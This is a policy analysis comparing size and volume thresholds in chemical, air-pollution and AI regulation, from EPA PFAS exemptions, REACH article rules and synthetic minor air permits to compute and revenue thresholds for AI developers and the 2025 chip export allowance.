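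Since 17 January 2025, neither exemption has been available for PFAS or for chemicals expected to break down into PFAS or contain them as impurities. The rule defines PFAS by chemical structure, including fluoropolymers such as non-stick coatings but excluding substances with only a single fluorinated carbon, which are less likely to persist. The EPA estimated that a full notice would cost a company about $61,000 more than an exemption application.

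Industry commenters objected that the EPA had no evidence that all PFAS are dangerous. The EPA replied that it had made no such finding. It was excluding PFAS because it could rarely resolve the scientific questions within 30 days and couldn't order tests under an exemption. That seems a sound reason to exclude a group of chemicals from a short review, and it doesn't require the agency to prove harm first.

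Under the same rule, a company must wait for the EPA's decision before starting production. Previously, it could start after 30 days if the agency had not responded. Decisions often take longer than that. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency has continued to miss the deadline and had a backlog of 571 new-chemical submissions of all kinds on 1 June 2026.

Other PBT chemicals remain eligible if they are unlikely to reach people or the environment, for instance because a semiconductor plant uses them in a closed system. ArentFox Schiff's *No Ban, No Problem* reports that two advocacy groups, Alaska Community Action on Toxics and the Environmental Defense Fund, argued in court that the EPA should have barred all PBT chemicals from the exemption. The autoworkers' union also sued. Bloomberg Law's *Critics Say EPA Chemicals Rule Fails to Protect Workers, Public*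 (2025) reports that the union and the advocacy groups wanted better protection for workers and no quick approvals for certain hazardous chemicals.

The Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the PBT provisions on 26 August. It reasoned that TSCA allows exemptions for "any new chemical substance" upon application, which lets the agency decide case by case. Congress could still change the exemption. *The Chemical Compound Q1* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) reports that a Senate discussion draft would write it into the statute with modifications.

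### Below ten tonnes in the EU

REACH does not require toxicity tests for substances below its one-tonne threshold. At any volume, a firm that sells a hazardous substance must still label it and notify the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) of its classification, and EU bans also apply to small amounts. But firms usually classify health hazards from existing information, so a company that knows nothing about a new substance's toxicity can put little about its health hazards on the label.

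Research has a separate exemption, which can cover much more than a tonne. A firm that is scaling up a process or trying out uses for a substance can notify ECHA and skip registration for five years, with an extension of up to five more, or ten for medicines. The substance must stay with the firm's staff and listed customers, and ECHA can impose conditions. This resembles the American exemption, except that the limits are on who handles the substance and for how long.

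Between 1 and 10 tonnes, many firms with an existing substance qualify for the reduced data set, which requires no new toxicity tests. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) explains how a firm decides whether it qualifies. The firm checks ECHA's inventory of substances with signs of hazard, existing registrations, published tests and computer predictions, then records its reasoning in the registration file. Firms that submit the full data pay no registration fee, which gives them some reason not to use the reduced set.

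ECHA's worked examples show how much a firm's data requirements depend on what is already known about a substance. In one, the substance goes into hobby glue for consumers, but the firm finds no sign of any hazard and does not have to provide toxicity tests. In another, the inventory flags a substance as a possible carcinogen, but the firm does not have to provide the full set of data because it holds evidence to the contrary. In a third, a customer uses the substance as a pigment in the coating of a consumer article. The firm must submit the one skin test it owns but no other health data, because there are no indications of harm. If nobody has tested a substance or anything similar, there may be no indications to find. The EPA treated unknown properties of PFAS as possible grounds for refusal, whereas under the EU rules a gap in the data can count in the firm's favour.

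REACH required the European Commission to review the low band, but the Commission's 2018 review of the regulation left the band's general data requirements unchanged. In its 2020 chemicals strategy, the Commission promised changes that would let authorities identify every carcinogen made in or imported into the EU, whatever the volume. This would break with the principle that data requirements increase with tonnage. The Commission first planned to propose the wider revision of REACH in 2022 and has repeatedly postponed it. Studies of how many harmful substances go undetected in the low band are hard to find, partly because the reduced files contain so little data.

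### Sparing small producers, and the legal limits

Industry's main argument for exemptions is that they support innovation. The American Chemistry Council (2026), a trade association, told the Ninth Circuit that its members had relied on the two American exemptions for decades to bring new chemistries to market. A full review costs the most relative to revenue when a product has few sales. For example, selling 1,000 kilograms of a specialty chemical at $20 a kilogram brings in $20,000, a third of the extra cost the EPA estimated for a PFAS notice.

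Exemptions also let EPA staff spend their limited time on chemicals that might cause cancer instead of on harmless dyes. The 2026 backlog makes this argument stronger than it was in 1995. It is less persuasive where nobody looks at the exempt chemical at all, because a regulator can't direct its effort away from harmless substances without knowing which ones they are.

Critics of volume limits raise two good objections. The first is that small amounts add up, both across many makers of one chemical and across many similar chemicals. The EPA's rule on combined volume covers multiple makers but not similar chemicals, so 600 different PFAS could each have qualified as low-volume. The second is that volume doesn't measure potency. The TRI requires a report on 10 pounds of a highly persistent chemical like mercury, while the exemption's limit of 10,000 kilograms is about 2,200 times higher. In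 the United States, the 30-day review can catch a potent chemical if the applicant has data or the EPA recognises the structure.

American courts also limit an agency's power to exempt small cases on its own initiative. *When the Exemption Becomes the Rule* (Stender, 2018) traces the main test to a 1979 decision, *Alabama Power v. Costle*. An agency may exempt a case when regulating it would "yield a gain of trivial or no value", unless the statute is too rigid to allow this. It may not exempt a case merely because the costs of regulating it exceed the benefits.

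Decomposing manure gives off ammonia and hydrogen sulphide, and large farms regularly exceeded the amounts that trigger a duty to report under two federal laws. In 2008 the EPA exempted farms from most of these reports, reasoning that it would rarely respond to one. A federal appeals court struck down the exemption in *Waterkeeper Alliance v. EPA* (2017). It found that the reports had more than trivial value, because public comments had shown they could help local officials trace a dangerous leak after a complaint. In 2018 Congress exempted farms from reporting under one of the two laws.

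The low-volume exemption has a firmer legal basis because TSCA expressly allows it. But the standard is demanding, since the EPA must find that the chemical will not present an unreasonable risk and cannot grant an exemption merely to spare the company inconvenience.

### The $500 million test for AI developers

California and New York reserve their heavier duties for AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In California, a developer that passes 10^26 operations in training a model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. It must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, but only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

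Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance. Chemical volume at least indirectly indicates exposure, but a developer can reach millions of people with no revenue by giving a model away. A developer can also train a large model without revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of 10^27 operations would cost about $700 million, so a start-up with similar funding could exceed California's compute threshold tenfold and not need a safety framework until its sales grew. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not face the extra duties until 2028.

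Bommasani and colleagues recommend stating what a policy should achieve before choosing its threshold. Revenue is a sensible measure if the aim is to spare small companies paperwork, but a poor one for deciding whose models need a risk assessment. A compromise based on the American chemical exemption would have a small developer file a short description of the model and its safeguards, and give a regulator a fixed time to ask for more information. The regulator would need enough staff to answer on time, which the EPA currently doesn't do.

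### The chip allowance of January 2025

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department included something like a low-volume exemption in its export rule for AI chips, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule required licences for most exports of advanced chips outside a group of close allies, but exempted small orders. Each recipient could receive up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" a year without a licence. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 counts as about 15,800 units, so the allowance was roughly 1,700 chips. Recipients headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo were not eligible.

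The department intended the allowance for universities and ordinary businesses, but 1,700 H100s are enough to train a large model. Running at 35% of their rated speed, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about six and a half months. Six recipients that pooled their chips could reach 10^26 operations in about 11 months. A buyer could also double its stock by ordering once in December and again in January.

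The export rule gave each recipient a separate allowance. Under the EPA's approach, a second buyer planning to join the same cluster would have had to show that the combined number of chips was still acceptable. The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, so it is not known how many buyers would have split their orders.

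## Imports, finished articles and production moved elsewhere

A firm that imports 20 tonnes of a flame retardant a year for a European sofa factory has to register the substance under REACH. If the factory moves outside the EU and ships its sofas back, the same 20 tonnes arrive inside the foam, and usually nobody has to register them. A volume trigger on substances therefore misses most of the chemicals that enter a country in finished products.

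### What REACH counts inside a product

Under REACH, an object is an article if its shape, surface or design matters more to its function than its chemical composition. A plastic chair is an article. ECHA's *Guidance on requirements for substances in articles* (2017) classes a wax crayon as a mixture, because its function depends on its wax and pigment. The guidance treats a printer cartridge as a container with a mixture inside, so the importer may have to register substances in the ink.

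Under Article 7 of the European Union's REACH regulation, a firm that makes or imports articles must register a substance in them only if the total in all its articles exceeds one tonne a year and the firm intends the articles to release the substance in normal use. In one of ECHA's examples, a lemon-scented toy contains 16 milligrams of D-limonene. The importer brings in a million toys a year, which contain 16 kilograms of the substance in total, so it doesn't have to register. It would have to import more than 62.5 million toys a year to pass the threshold.

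The second condition excludes accidental releases, such as a flame retardant that escapes from foam into house dust. These releases can matter a great deal. *Advancing REACH* (Führ, Schenten and colleagues, 2020) reports that substances used in articles turn up in infants' cord blood and in the fat of people and animals around the world, including those that never touched the articles. It describes the article rules as "a foreign body" in REACH.

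Firms have a separate duty for substances on the Candidate List, the EU's list of substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer. A firm must notify ECHA if a listed substance makes up more than 0.1% of an article's weight and the firm's articles above that concentration contain more than one tonne of the substance a year in total. The firm must report the substance, its use and a tonnage range, but need not run new tests. According to ECHA's *Notification of substances in articles*, the notice is due within six months of the listing. A firm is exempt if it can rule out exposure, including at disposal, or if anyone has already registered the substance for that use. ECHA warns that proving an exemption can take more work than notifying.

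ECHA can also order a firm to register a substance in its articles if the total exceeds one tonne and the agency has grounds to suspect a release that poses a risk. But ECHA needs some evidence about the product first, and the firm may never have had to report anything. Public examples of such an order are hard to find.

### The bicycle and its handlebar grips

Until 2015, regulators disagreed about what the 0.1% was a percentage of. In 2011 the European Commission and ECHA advised firms to calculate it from the weight of the whole product. Germany, France, Sweden and several other countries wanted to apply the limit to each component. The Ecologist's *EU Court overrules regulators, protects people from toxic chemicals* describes how two French trade associations, for retailers and for DIY shops, challenged their government's notice applying the limit to each component.

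ECHA's guidance uses the example of an importer of 10,000 bicycles a year, and the table takes its figures for the parts from that example. The third column assumes that a bicycle weighs 15 kilograms. Each part contains a different listed substance.

| Part | Share of the part's weight | Share of the whole bicycle | Amount in 10,000 bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two handlebar grips | 0.5% | 0.003% | 5 kg |
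| Painted frame | 0.05% | 0.03% | 38 kg |
| Two inner tubes | 20% | 0.27% | 400 kg |
| Two tyres | 4.7% | 0.31% | 470 kg |

If the limit applied to the whole bicycle, the tubes and tyres would exceed it but the grips would be about 30 times below it. The same grips sold as spare parts would be five times above it. The EU's Court of Justice ended this inconsistency in September 2015 by applying the limit to each component. According to the Court's *Articles incorporated as components of a complex product must be notified* (2015), REACH has no special rule for products made of several articles, so a grip remains an article once fitted to a bicycle.

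The importer of a bicycle therefore also counts as importing its grips. A European bicycle maker that buys grips from another European firm doesn't have to notify ECHA about them, because that duty falls on the firm that made them. The judges accepted that importers may struggle to get information from foreign suppliers, but held that this doesn't change their duty to notify.

Even after the ruling, this importer has nothing to notify to ECHA, because each substance totals less than a tonne. To reach a tonne from the grips alone, it would have to import more than two million bicycles. The ruling matters more for a separate duty, with no tonnage threshold, to tell customers about listed substances above 0.1%. The German Federal Ministry for the Environment's *European judges strengthen right to information about dangerous substances in articles* (2015) explains that information about the grip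 must now be passed on from its maker to the buyer of the bicycle. Consumers who ask must get an answer within 45 days.

Industry objected to the work involved. Inside Energy & Environment's *EU Court of Justice decides on complex articles under REACH* (2015) comments that the Court gave little weight to proportionality and international trade. Orgalime's *Comments on draft ECHA REACH Guidance on Requirements for Substances in Articles*, from the engineering industry, called the resulting duty to inform customers unworkable, above all for small firms. The complaint is reasonable, since a car has thousands of components, but a limit gives no protection if a firm can meet it by attaching the part to something heavier.

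Some of this dilution remains. The frame's dry paint contains 4% of a listed substance, but ECHA calculates the concentration over the whole seven-kilogram frame, which brings it down to 0.05%. The agency says it chose this method for practical reasons.

In 2021 the EU added a public database, SCIP, to which suppliers must report articles containing more than 0.1% of a listed substance, regardless of tonnage. In December 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the database to reduce paperwork.

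### Imported articles in the United States

American chemical law generally exempts finished articles. A firm must notify the EPA under the Toxic Substances Control Act if it imports 20 tonnes of a new dye, but not if the same 20 tonnes arrive in 2,000 tonnes of shirts. The EPA can remove this exemption for a particular chemical if it finds a reasonable potential for exposure through the article. It did so in 2020 for certain long-chain PFAS in the surface coatings of imported goods.

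The agency went much further in 2023. Congress had told it to collect information from everyone who had made PFAS since 2011, and importing counts as making under the act. The EPA's rule therefore covered importers of finished goods such as raincoats and frying pans, with no minimum quantity or concentration. These importers had to report only what they knew or could reasonably find out, on a shorter form. The EPA estimated that the rule would cost industry more than $800 million.

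In November 2025, before any reports were due, the agency proposed to exempt imported articles and products containing less than 0.1% PFAS. It argued that article importers would have little to report. That may be true of a shop that bought jackets in 2012, but the exemption would also leave the government without a count of the PFAS that enter the country in products. Minnesota instead requires makers to report products with intentionally added PFAS that they sell in the state, wherever the factory is.

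### Inspections and smuggled refrigerants

Compliance with the article rules is poor where inspectors have looked. In a project that ended in 2019, authorities in 15 European countries checked 682 articles and found listed substances above 0.1% in 12% of them, and 88% of the suppliers of those articles had not given their customers enough information. In a later check of more than 2,400 consumer products, which ECHA reported in 2023, about 18% broke legal limits on hazardous substances, and the rate was highest for electrical toys. Inspectors tend to pick products they suspect, so these rates are probably higher than for goods overall.

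The EU's quotas on sales of hydrofluorocarbons, which are used as refrigerants, took effect in 2015. At first, imported air conditioners already filled with gas needed no quota, so manufacturers abroad had an advantage over those that bought their gas in Europe. Since 2017, importers of filled equipment have also had to cover the gas with quota.

In 2018 the limit fell to 63% of its baseline, the prices of the most heavily weighted gases rose several-fold, and smuggling followed. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, compared customs data with the quota and estimated that 16.3 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent entered illegally that year, or about 16% of the legal limit. That is equivalent to roughly 4,200 tonnes of the supermarket refrigerant R-404A.

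The estimate is uncertain because a wrong customs code can look like smuggling, and seizures have been a small fraction of the estimated amount. But the incentive to smuggle was clear, because legal and illegal cylinders contain the same gas and only the legal ones use up quota. The 2024 regulation requires countries to set maximum fines of at least five times the market value of the gas.

### Production that moved within firms

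The best measurements of firms moving production in response to regulation come from the US Clean Air Act, and those rules depend mainly on a plant's location. The EPA designates areas whose air violates a national standard, and polluting plants there face stricter requirements than plants elsewhere. Volume plays a secondary part, as new plants generally count as major sources at 100 tons of emissions a year in these areas and at 250 tons outside them. The studies therefore measure how firms respond to geographic boundaries, and quantity thresholds may have different effects.

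*The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation* (Curtis, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential census records for 1963 to 1987 to compare plants in four groups of heavily polluting industries, such as paper and steel, inside and outside 274 counties that were regulated because they exceeded the limit for airborne particles in the early 1970s. By 1987, employment at the regulated plants had fallen by 26% relative to the others, and sales by 30%. Regulated plants owned by multi-plant firms were 15 percentage points more likely to have closed, while regulation did not affect closures of single-plant firms. Firms with more of their workforce in regulated counties also expanded more at their unregulated plants.

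The 26% overstates the jobs lost because the comparison counts each relocated job twice. If two counties have 1,000 jobs each and 100 move from one to the other, the gap is 200 although no job has disappeared. Curtis and colleagues used an economic model to separate activity that moved from activity that stopped. In the model, sales fell by 8.7% at regulated plants and rose by 5.1% at unregulated ones, so about 40% of the gap was activity that moved, known as leakage. This split depends on the model, and some of the estimates in this working paper are provisional.

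A 2002 study by Michael Greenstone implies job losses about a quarter as large. He measured shorter-run effects, assumed that a county's plants were free of the rules once its air met the standard, and used cleaner industries in the same counties as a comparison. Curtis and colleagues found that those industries also shrank by about 10%, which would make the effect on polluting industries look smaller. They think the rules may have reached the cleaner industries too.

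Emissions leakage can be larger than job leakage. Samy Soliman (2020), in *Intrafirm Leakage*, studied the tightening of the ozone standard that put about 200 more counties under regulation in 2004. He matched emissions reported to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) with the accounts of listed companies. Regulated plants cut their emissions of volatile organic compounds, which help form ozone, by 19% to 24%. Unregulated plants of the same firms in the same industry increased theirs by 28% to 30%, and on average the firms' total emissions did not fall. He found no such shift in industries whose goods are costly to transport, such as concrete.

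Soliman's estimate for the unregulated plants is about three times that of Matthew Gibson, who studied particle pollution. Soliman suggests this is because the ozone rules were more disruptive and because he matched plants to firms more accurately. But without an adjustment for each county's changes from year to year, the increase at unregulated plants was small and not statistically significant. The TRI's threshold also affects his data, because an existing plant that grows past the reporting quantity looks like a new one.

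The two studies differ on whether leakage cancelled the environmental benefit. Curtis and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in particle pollution in nearby unregulated counties, and estimated that the rules saved about 10,500 lives a year. Soliman found a full offset, but for a different pollutant and only among large listed companies, so both findings could be right.

The closest evidence on leakage under a capacity threshold comes from the EU Emissions Trading System. Soliman cites a study by Jonathan Colmer and colleagues whose early results hinted at leakage within firms but weren't statistically significant. In the later version, regulated French manufacturers cut their emissions by 14% to 16%, with no sign that they had moved emissions elsewhere.

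### Models trained abroad

Unlike concrete, a trained AI model is a file that costs almost nothing to ship. If the EU regulated only training runs inside its borders, developers could train elsewhere and sell to Europeans. The AI Act instead attaches its duties to placing a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based or trained it, so a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP counts the same in Texas as in Finland.

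A developer can also supply a model to the EU without delivering the file. A recital of the AI Act lists access through an online interface as one way to place a model on the market, alongside downloads and physical copies. REACH has no equivalent, because a foreign-made solvent must enter the EU before anyone there can use it. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there, which foreign chemical makers may do but don't have to. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

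The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat models inside finished products much as the Court treated the grips. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from a model's distribution, and another company builds the model into a product it sells there, the second company counts as the model's provider. The bicycle importer can have a grip tested in a laboratory, but a company that didn't train a model can't recover the training records by testing it, so the company would probably choose another model.

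The licence for Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, already excluded people and companies based in the EU from using the models directly, though they could use products that contained them.

Open-weight models are harder to control. Suppose a developer with no business or assets in the EU trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and posts the weights on a website in its own country. The act may well apply because Europeans can download the model, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine. Customs officers can seize smuggled refrigerant at the border, but there is no similar check on downloads.

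A destination rule prevents developers from avoiding regulation by moving training abroad, but it misses models that never reach the market. The AI Act generally doesn't cover a model that a developer uses only for internal work, unless that work is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A company in California could train a model with 10^27 operations, use it only for its own research and have no obligations under the Act. If someone stole the model, they could still use it for cyberattacks on Europeans. A destination rule for a flame retardant also misses pollution from the foreign factory, but most of that pollution stays nearby.

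Only a rule at the place of development can reliably reach such a model. California has one for companies within its reach, requiring large developers to report on the risks of internal use. Executive Order 14110 would have added another check by requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The Commerce Department proposed the details in January 2024 but never finalised them.

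New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, combined the two approaches by covering models developed, deployed or operating in whole or in part in the state. That wording doesn't cover a model that a company develops and keeps entirely in another country.

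## Bunching below thresholds and synthetic minor permits

A firm slightly over a threshold can often escape the rule by reducing its quantity, without the expense of moving production abroad. Tens of thousands of American plants do this openly under the Clean Air Act by accepting permits that limit their emissions.

### Potential to emit

A plant's potential to emit is the most pollution it could release in a year, given its design and any enforceable limits on its operation. Unless a permit says otherwise, the calculation assumes that the plant runs at full load for all 8,760 hours of the year:

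Potential to emit (tons a year) = pounds per hour × hours per year ÷ 2,000

A boiler that releases 34.25 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour would release 150 tons if it ran all year, and this figure is its potential to emit. At the usual threshold of 100 tons a year it is a major source, even if its owner runs it for only 2,000 hours a year and it releases 34 tons. If the owner accepts a permit limit of 5,550 hours a year, the potential to emit falls to 95 tons and the plant becomes a synthetic minor source, meaning one that would be major without its permit limits. The limit still allows more hours than the owner uses. Capping the boiler's fuel at 63% of what it could burn in a year also lowers its potential to emit to about 95 tons. Other plants accept a limit on output or agree to run equipment that removes part of the pollution.

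In return, a plant avoids the federal operating permit for major sources and the monitoring and reporting that come with it. A new plant in an area where the air fails federal standards also avoids the strictest control standard and the duty to offset its emissions by paying for cuts elsewhere.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's audit *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021) counted 27,498 synthetic minors and 12,282 major sources in 2019. Oil and gas extraction and asphalt mixing had the most synthetic minors. Landlords of apartment buildings ranked fifth, presumably because of their boilers.

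### How economists measure bunching

Bunching is an excess of firms just below a threshold. To measure it, economists sort firms by size, estimate how many would fall in each size class without the threshold, assuming a smooth distribution, and compare that estimate with the actual number. The figures below are invented.

| Potential to emit, tons a year | Plants expected | Plants observed | Difference |
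|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 90 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 90 to 100 | 380 | 860 | +480 |
| 100 to 110 | 360 | 70 | −290 |
| 110 to 120 | 340 | 150 | −190 |
| 120 to 130 | 320 | 320 | 0 |

The 480 extra plants below 100 tons match the 480 missing above it, so the extra plants would probably have been between 100 and 120 tons without the rule. The width of the gap also gives an idea of what the rule costs, since owners shrank plants that would otherwise have been at 119 tons but not those that would have been at 125.

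Nobody can observe the values in the "expected" column, so economists usually estimate them by fitting a smooth curve to the firms far from the threshold or by using the distribution from before the rule existed. Both methods can go wrong, for instance if engineers tend to round their estimates to 100.

Counting firms near the threshold can also miss much of the effect, because a threshold may hold back a few growing firms each year until there are fewer firms of every size above it. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, studied the abolition of a payroll tax threshold based on firm size. They estimate that the threshold had reduced the number of firms above it by 18% and employment at the firms it affected by 10%. A conventional comparison of affected and unaffected firms over time showed almost no effect.

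### Air permits at 10, 25 and 100 tons

*Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, a set of slides by Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025), is the largest study of bunching under the Clean Air Act. It uses the potential to emit of 46,348 facilities, collected from permits in nine states, with about half of the data from Illinois. The major-source threshold was 100 tons for most facilities, 25 tons in areas with severe air pollution, and 10 tons around Los Angeles. The slides show plants bunching below the threshold in each group. This helps to rule out rounding as the explanation, because rounding would produce bunching at the same levels everywhere.

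They then fitted a model in which a major source pays a fixed cost and a higher price for each ton it emits. In this model, being slightly above 100 tons is never worthwhile for a plant, because the extra output would not cover the cost of being major. The smallest plant for which being major is worthwhile has a potential to emit of 123.6 tons (standard error 1.6). Some real permits fall between 100 and 123.6 tons, which the model accounts for with random variation of about 8% in potential to emit.

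Major sources also face more enforcement. Ozaltun and colleagues combined inspections, certifications, violations and penalties into one index, which is about 0.5 standard deviations higher for plants above the threshold than for those below it. Inspectors who visit more often will also find more violations, so the higher index doesn't show that larger plants comply less. The added enforcement gives owners another reason to stay below the threshold.

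It is less clear how much pollution the bunching prevents. Near the threshold, plants released only about a fifth of their potential to emit. A plant with a potential of 120 tons that releases 24 can therefore accept a cap of 99 tons without changing its operations. Some of the bunching must come from plants like this, though the study also concludes that many large firms really shrink.

The slides give preliminary estimates of the rules' implied cost, roughly $400 per ton of nitrogen oxides and $3,000 per ton of particulate matter. They also outline a comparison of the present threshold with five alternatives, including treating every plant as minor, treating every plant as major, and an optimal threshold. Those results were not yet available in September 2025, and in August 2026 Shapiro's website still listed the project as work in progress, with slides but no paper. So there is good evidence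 that the threshold changes plants' decisions, but no estimate yet of whether it makes the country better off.

### New firms and new barns

California's carbon market has covered facilities that emit 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent or more a year since 2013. Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, compared the distribution of emissions in 2011 and 2013 and found many more firms just below the threshold in 2013. Almost all of the difference came from firms that were not in the 2011 data. The distribution was nearly identical in both years among firms present in both. He suggests that existing firms would have to replace expensive equipment to get below the threshold, while new firms can choose their equipment with the rule in mind.

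That is plausible, but California also lowered its general reporting threshold from 25,000 to 10,000 tonnes in about the same years, so some of the apparent newcomers may be small existing firms that had not had to report before. The statistical test for a break at 25,000 tonnes is significant only in 2015, 2017, 2020 and 2021.

On average, 40% of the firms in the data were below the threshold, but they produced only 1.1% of the emissions, so the exemption leaves very little pollution uncovered, even with some deliberate avoidance. In Oumarou's model, the exemption's main harm is economic, because firms that could use resources well stay small. Removing the exemption would raise productivity by 0.2%.

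Hog farms also face a size threshold under the Clean Water Act. A farm that confines 2,500 or more hogs weighing over 55 pounds counts as a large feeding operation and must follow stricter rules on manure. Stacy Sneeringer and Nigel Key, economists at the US Department of Agriculture, reported in 2011 that some hog farms seemed to avoid these rules by staying just under the limit. A farm with 2,400 hogs produces about 96% as much manure as one with 2,500, so staying under the limit does little to protect rivers.

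### Whether the permit limits hold

A synthetic minor permit reduces pollution only if the plant complies with it and someone can check that it does. The 2021 audit examined 30 permits at 16 natural gas facilities in Colorado and Oklahoma and found that 23 did not fully follow the EPA's guidance. The table lists the main faults in the 523 individual limits in those permits.

| Fault | Limits affected |
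|---|---|
| Too little evidence to support the number | 96 |
| Too little monitoring of the control equipment | 55 |
| No stated method for checking compliance | 26 |
| Time period not in line with the guidance | 25 |

The audit's summary gives slightly different figures for the first fault, 102 of 529 limits. Either way, it affects nearly one limit in five.

Control equipment is the weakest point of synthetic minor permits. One facility would release 1,127 tons of volatile organic compounds a year without controls. Its permit assumes that a device that burns the vapours destroys 95% of them, which leaves 56 tons. If the device destroyed less than about 91%, the facility would exceed the 100-ton threshold, and at 60% it would release 451 tons. In a 2014 study, EPA researchers found a device destroying only 60% of the vapours at one of eight sites. Inspectors normally check that the pilot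 light is on and that there is no smoke, but these checks don't show whether the device destroys 95% or 85%.

A plant permitted close to the threshold has even less room for error. At another facility, with a permitted total of 95 tons, the auditors calculated that the total would exceed 100 tons if one of its four devices ran at 60% for about six days.

The auditors did not find that these facilities had exceeded the threshold. Colorado officials told them that companies' own field tests show the devices reach 95% most of the time, and both states had inspected every facility on schedule. The sample covers only one industry in two states. More direct evidence comes from wood pellet plants, 21 of which the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, examined in 2018. The group found that seven had exceeded their permit limits and another four had permits that lacked necessary controls.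 Most of the plants had accepted a blanket limit such as 249 tons, just below a 250-ton threshold, with no matching limit on production. A federal court had found in 1988 that blanket limits of this kind can't be enforced in practice.

Regulators also have to know which plants are close to the threshold. Non-binding EPA guidance asks state and local agencies to list synthetic minors whose potential to emit is at least 80% of the threshold and to inspect them every five years. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight* (2024) reports that neither Texas nor the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region had identified these plants. The auditors found 18 plants in Texas that seemed to qualify, 11 of which the state had not visited in six years. The Los Angeles agency had not visited 27 of 109, and it disputed that these plants belonged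 in the category.

Neighbours can act as a further check if they see a draft permit in time to object. Oklahoma didn't open individual synthetic minor permits to public comment until its rules changed in 2021. In July 2026, EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026) proposed to loosen the federal requirement for public participation. State and local agencies would decide how much participation these permits need, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes to Revise Public Participation Rules for Minor Air Quality Decisions* (2026). The consultancy ALL4's *Proposed Revisions to Minor New Source Review Public Participation Requirements* (2026) notes that the proposal includes synthetic minors. The EPA maintains that the proposal doesn't weaken environmental protection, since emission standards stay the same. But a synthetic minor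 avoids some of those standards because of its permit, so mistakes in the permit matter more than they would for a plant that is small by design.

### Proof of volume under REACH

A chemical maker in the EU can reduce its duties by moving to a lower tonnage band. If it moves from the 100–1,000 tonne band to the 10–100 tonne band, for instance, it no longer has to propose a 90-day toxicity study. It also becomes less likely to face an audit. By 2017, after ten years of checks, ECHA had examined 7.3% of registration files above 1,000 tonnes but only 3.8% of those between 100 and 1,000.

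Awkward cases arise when a firm lowers its tonnage band after ECHA has sent it a draft decision demanding more tests. In 2019 the agency refused to take such changes into account. Steptoe's *European Chemicals Agency to Consider Tonnage Downgrades After the Draft Decision* explains that the agency's Board of Appeal overturned this approach in November 2021. ECHA's *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account* (2022) then set the condition that the firm must prove how much it made or imported in the preceding calendar year.

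BASF tested this condition with 1,6-dichlorohexane, which it had registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes. It received a draft decision in January 2022 and lowered its tonnage band in May, saying that an outside customer that had always taken more than 100 tonnes a year had cut its future orders. ECHA rejected the change because BASF's 2021 output was still in the higher band.

*Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2024) annulled that part of ECHA's decision. It held that the previous year's volume is only one piece of evidence, and that ECHA should also have considered output in 2022 and the loss of the customer. A firm may not lower its band mainly to escape the draft decision, but ECHA must prove that this was the main reason. The Board did not decide whether BASF's explanation was true.

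The ruling is fair to a firm whose market has shrunk, but it makes avoidance harder to stop. ECHA can easily check last year's tonnage, but evidence of a firm's motive usually has to come from the firm's own documents. Little was at stake for safety in BASF's case, because another registrant in the higher band still had to supply the data. In its advice to registrants, ECHA asks for volumes from the previous and current years and tells firms not to lower their band for a temporary dip.

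### Releases that vanish from the register

Thresholds can also distort the data that regulators use to judge their success. Suppose a factory processes 26,000 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000 pounds of it. The next year it processes 24,000 pounds and releases 1,850. It is now below the TRI's 25,000-pound threshold and stops reporting, so the public record shows a fall of 2,000 pounds when the real fall was 150.

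Bennear (2008) estimated in *What do we really know?* that up to 40% of the observed decline in reported toxic releases in Massachusetts may have come from facilities that no longer had to report. Rankings that sort facilities into four groups by performance could be wrong up to 45% of the time. Neither problem requires a firm to have avoided the threshold on purpose, and a register with a threshold will tend to overstate progress whenever firms are shrinking.

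Similarly, if the number of AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP fell, a regulator couldn't tell from that count alone whether developers had stopped building powerful models or had found ways to train them with less compute.

### Is there bunching below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP?

No study appears to have measured bunching below a compute threshold, and public evidence that a developer shortened a run to stay under one is hard to find. This is weak evidence either way, because the data are so poor. Outside estimates can be off by a factor of two or more, so a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could easily be estimated at 2 × 10^25.

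Bunching is also hard to detect because there are so few models. Suppose ten models a year would normally fall between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25, and researchers count 15. Chance alone would produce 15 or more about one time in twelve, even if every compute estimate were exact. The Clean Air Act study, by contrast, covered tens of thousands of plants.

Compute figures that developers calculate themselves would be better, but the EU lets a developer's estimate be off by 30%, which is wider than the 24% gap above the air permit threshold. A regulator might therefore find models bunched below 10^25 because developers chose favourable estimates without changing how they trained.

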